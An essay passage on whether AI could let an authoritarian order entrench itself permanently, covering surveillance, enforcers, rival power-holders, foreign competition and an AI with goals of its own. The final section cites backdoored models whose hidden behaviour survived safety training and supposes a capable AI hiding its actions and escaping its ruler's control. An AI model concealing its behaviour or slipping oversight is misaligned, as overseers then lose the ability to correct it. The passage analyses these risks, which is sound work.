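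Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's retreat from its "zero Covid" policy after the protests of November 2022. Local officials had enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years, and the protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the police no forbidden words to punish. This shows that a powerful surveillance state can misjudge how much people will tolerate. But it is weaker evidence about AI, because the lockdowns were also damaging the economy and failing to stop a very infectious variant of the virus. The government also survived, so backing off may be a good way for a ruler to keep power and not a sign that he is losing it.

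Surveillance works partly because people believe that it sees everything. The University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”* summarises Anastasopoulos and Lian's advice to democratic movements, which includes teaching people how often surveillance systems fail. This may reduce fear where the systems are weak. If the systems improve, the same lesson could lead people to do things that are no longer safe.

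A defender of the lock-in argument can reply that a better system makes fewer errors of both kinds, and that a ruler can tolerate the rest if his punishments are mild. Prediction will never be perfect, however strong AI becomes, because opponents adapt to it. But a ruler would need prediction less if AI let him reliably stop a revolt after it starts, because he could then ignore most of the people who might join one.

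People still carry out most arrests. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that a regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey, however good its surveillance is. Today, this is the strongest objection to the idea that an AI-backed order could last. The objection would largely disappear if robots could do the work of soldiers and police, which is also what makes AI-enabled coups possible.

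### Rivals at home and abroad

Rulers with an automated police force could still fight over who gives it orders. Suppose the president, the army chief and the head of the AI programme each hold a key, and the system acts when any two agree. None of them can seize power alone, but any two can remove the third. If all three have to agree, each has a veto and can demand large concessions in return for consent. Stronger AI makes the keys more valuable, which gives the ruling coalition more to fight over.

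A ruler who kept the only key himself would face the old problem of succession. If he gave his heir a copy, the heir might use it to take power early, but without one the heir might never get control. The ruler could solve this by leaving the AI in charge after his death, with orders to preserve his system. Finnveden and colleagues' argument makes this conceivable, but he would have to trust the AI more than dictators usually trust anyone.

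Some rulers would have a strong reason to try to make their rule permanent. Geddes and colleagues report that 69% of leaders who had dominated their regimes personally were exiled, imprisoned or killed soon after they lost power, compared with 37% of those who led through a dominant party. Leaders whose regimes gave way to democracy were more than twice as likely to escape these fates as those whose regimes gave way to another autocracy. A believable promise of safety might therefore persuade a ruler to leave before he tries to stay forever, though someone responsible for terrible crimes may then go unpunished.

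Other countries are a more lasting obstacle. An order that never changes its goals may reject useful ideas because they threaten it. If its economy and a rival's start at the same size, but its economy grows by 2% a year and the rival's by 3%, the rival's will be 2.7 times as large after a century and more than 130 times as large after five. The rival could then probably outspend it on weapons and AI.

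This assumes that rigidity slows growth. An AI-run economy might grow just as fast while its government stayed the same, since inventing a better battery doesn't require free elections. A weaker state can also survive if attacking it is too dangerous. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice and remains far poorer than South Korea, but it has nuclear weapons and support from China. Even so, a government with far stronger AI would still face rivalry, because its rivals would have that AI too. Rivalry would end only if one power dominated the rest or all of them agreed not to compete. This is why Caplan worried so much about world government, and why a treaty to control dangerous AI would need limits on the body that enforces it.

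### An AI with goals of its own

A ruler who replaces unreliable people with AI may find the AI unreliable too. Safety training can fail to remove hidden behaviour, as it did with the models that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write insecure code. Developers may also give a system slightly wrong goals without noticing. Such an error could matter a great deal if the system governs a country for centuries, even if it would hardly matter in an office assistant.

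The objection that an AI might not follow its instructions may become stronger as AI becomes more capable, while other objections to lock-in mostly weaken. A very capable system would be better at finding flaws in its instructions and at hiding what it was doing. Finnveden and colleagues assume that alignment has been solved. If that assumption is right, a ruler could use the solution as easily as a democracy could, so research that makes AI safer also makes deliberate lock-in more feasible.

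If the ruler loses control of the AI, his plan fails, but the public doesn't necessarily gain. The AI could preserve an order that nobody had chosen. To guard against this, he could keep engineers who can retrain the system or switch it off. But those engineers could threaten to switch it off, so he would again have to bargain with people he depends on.
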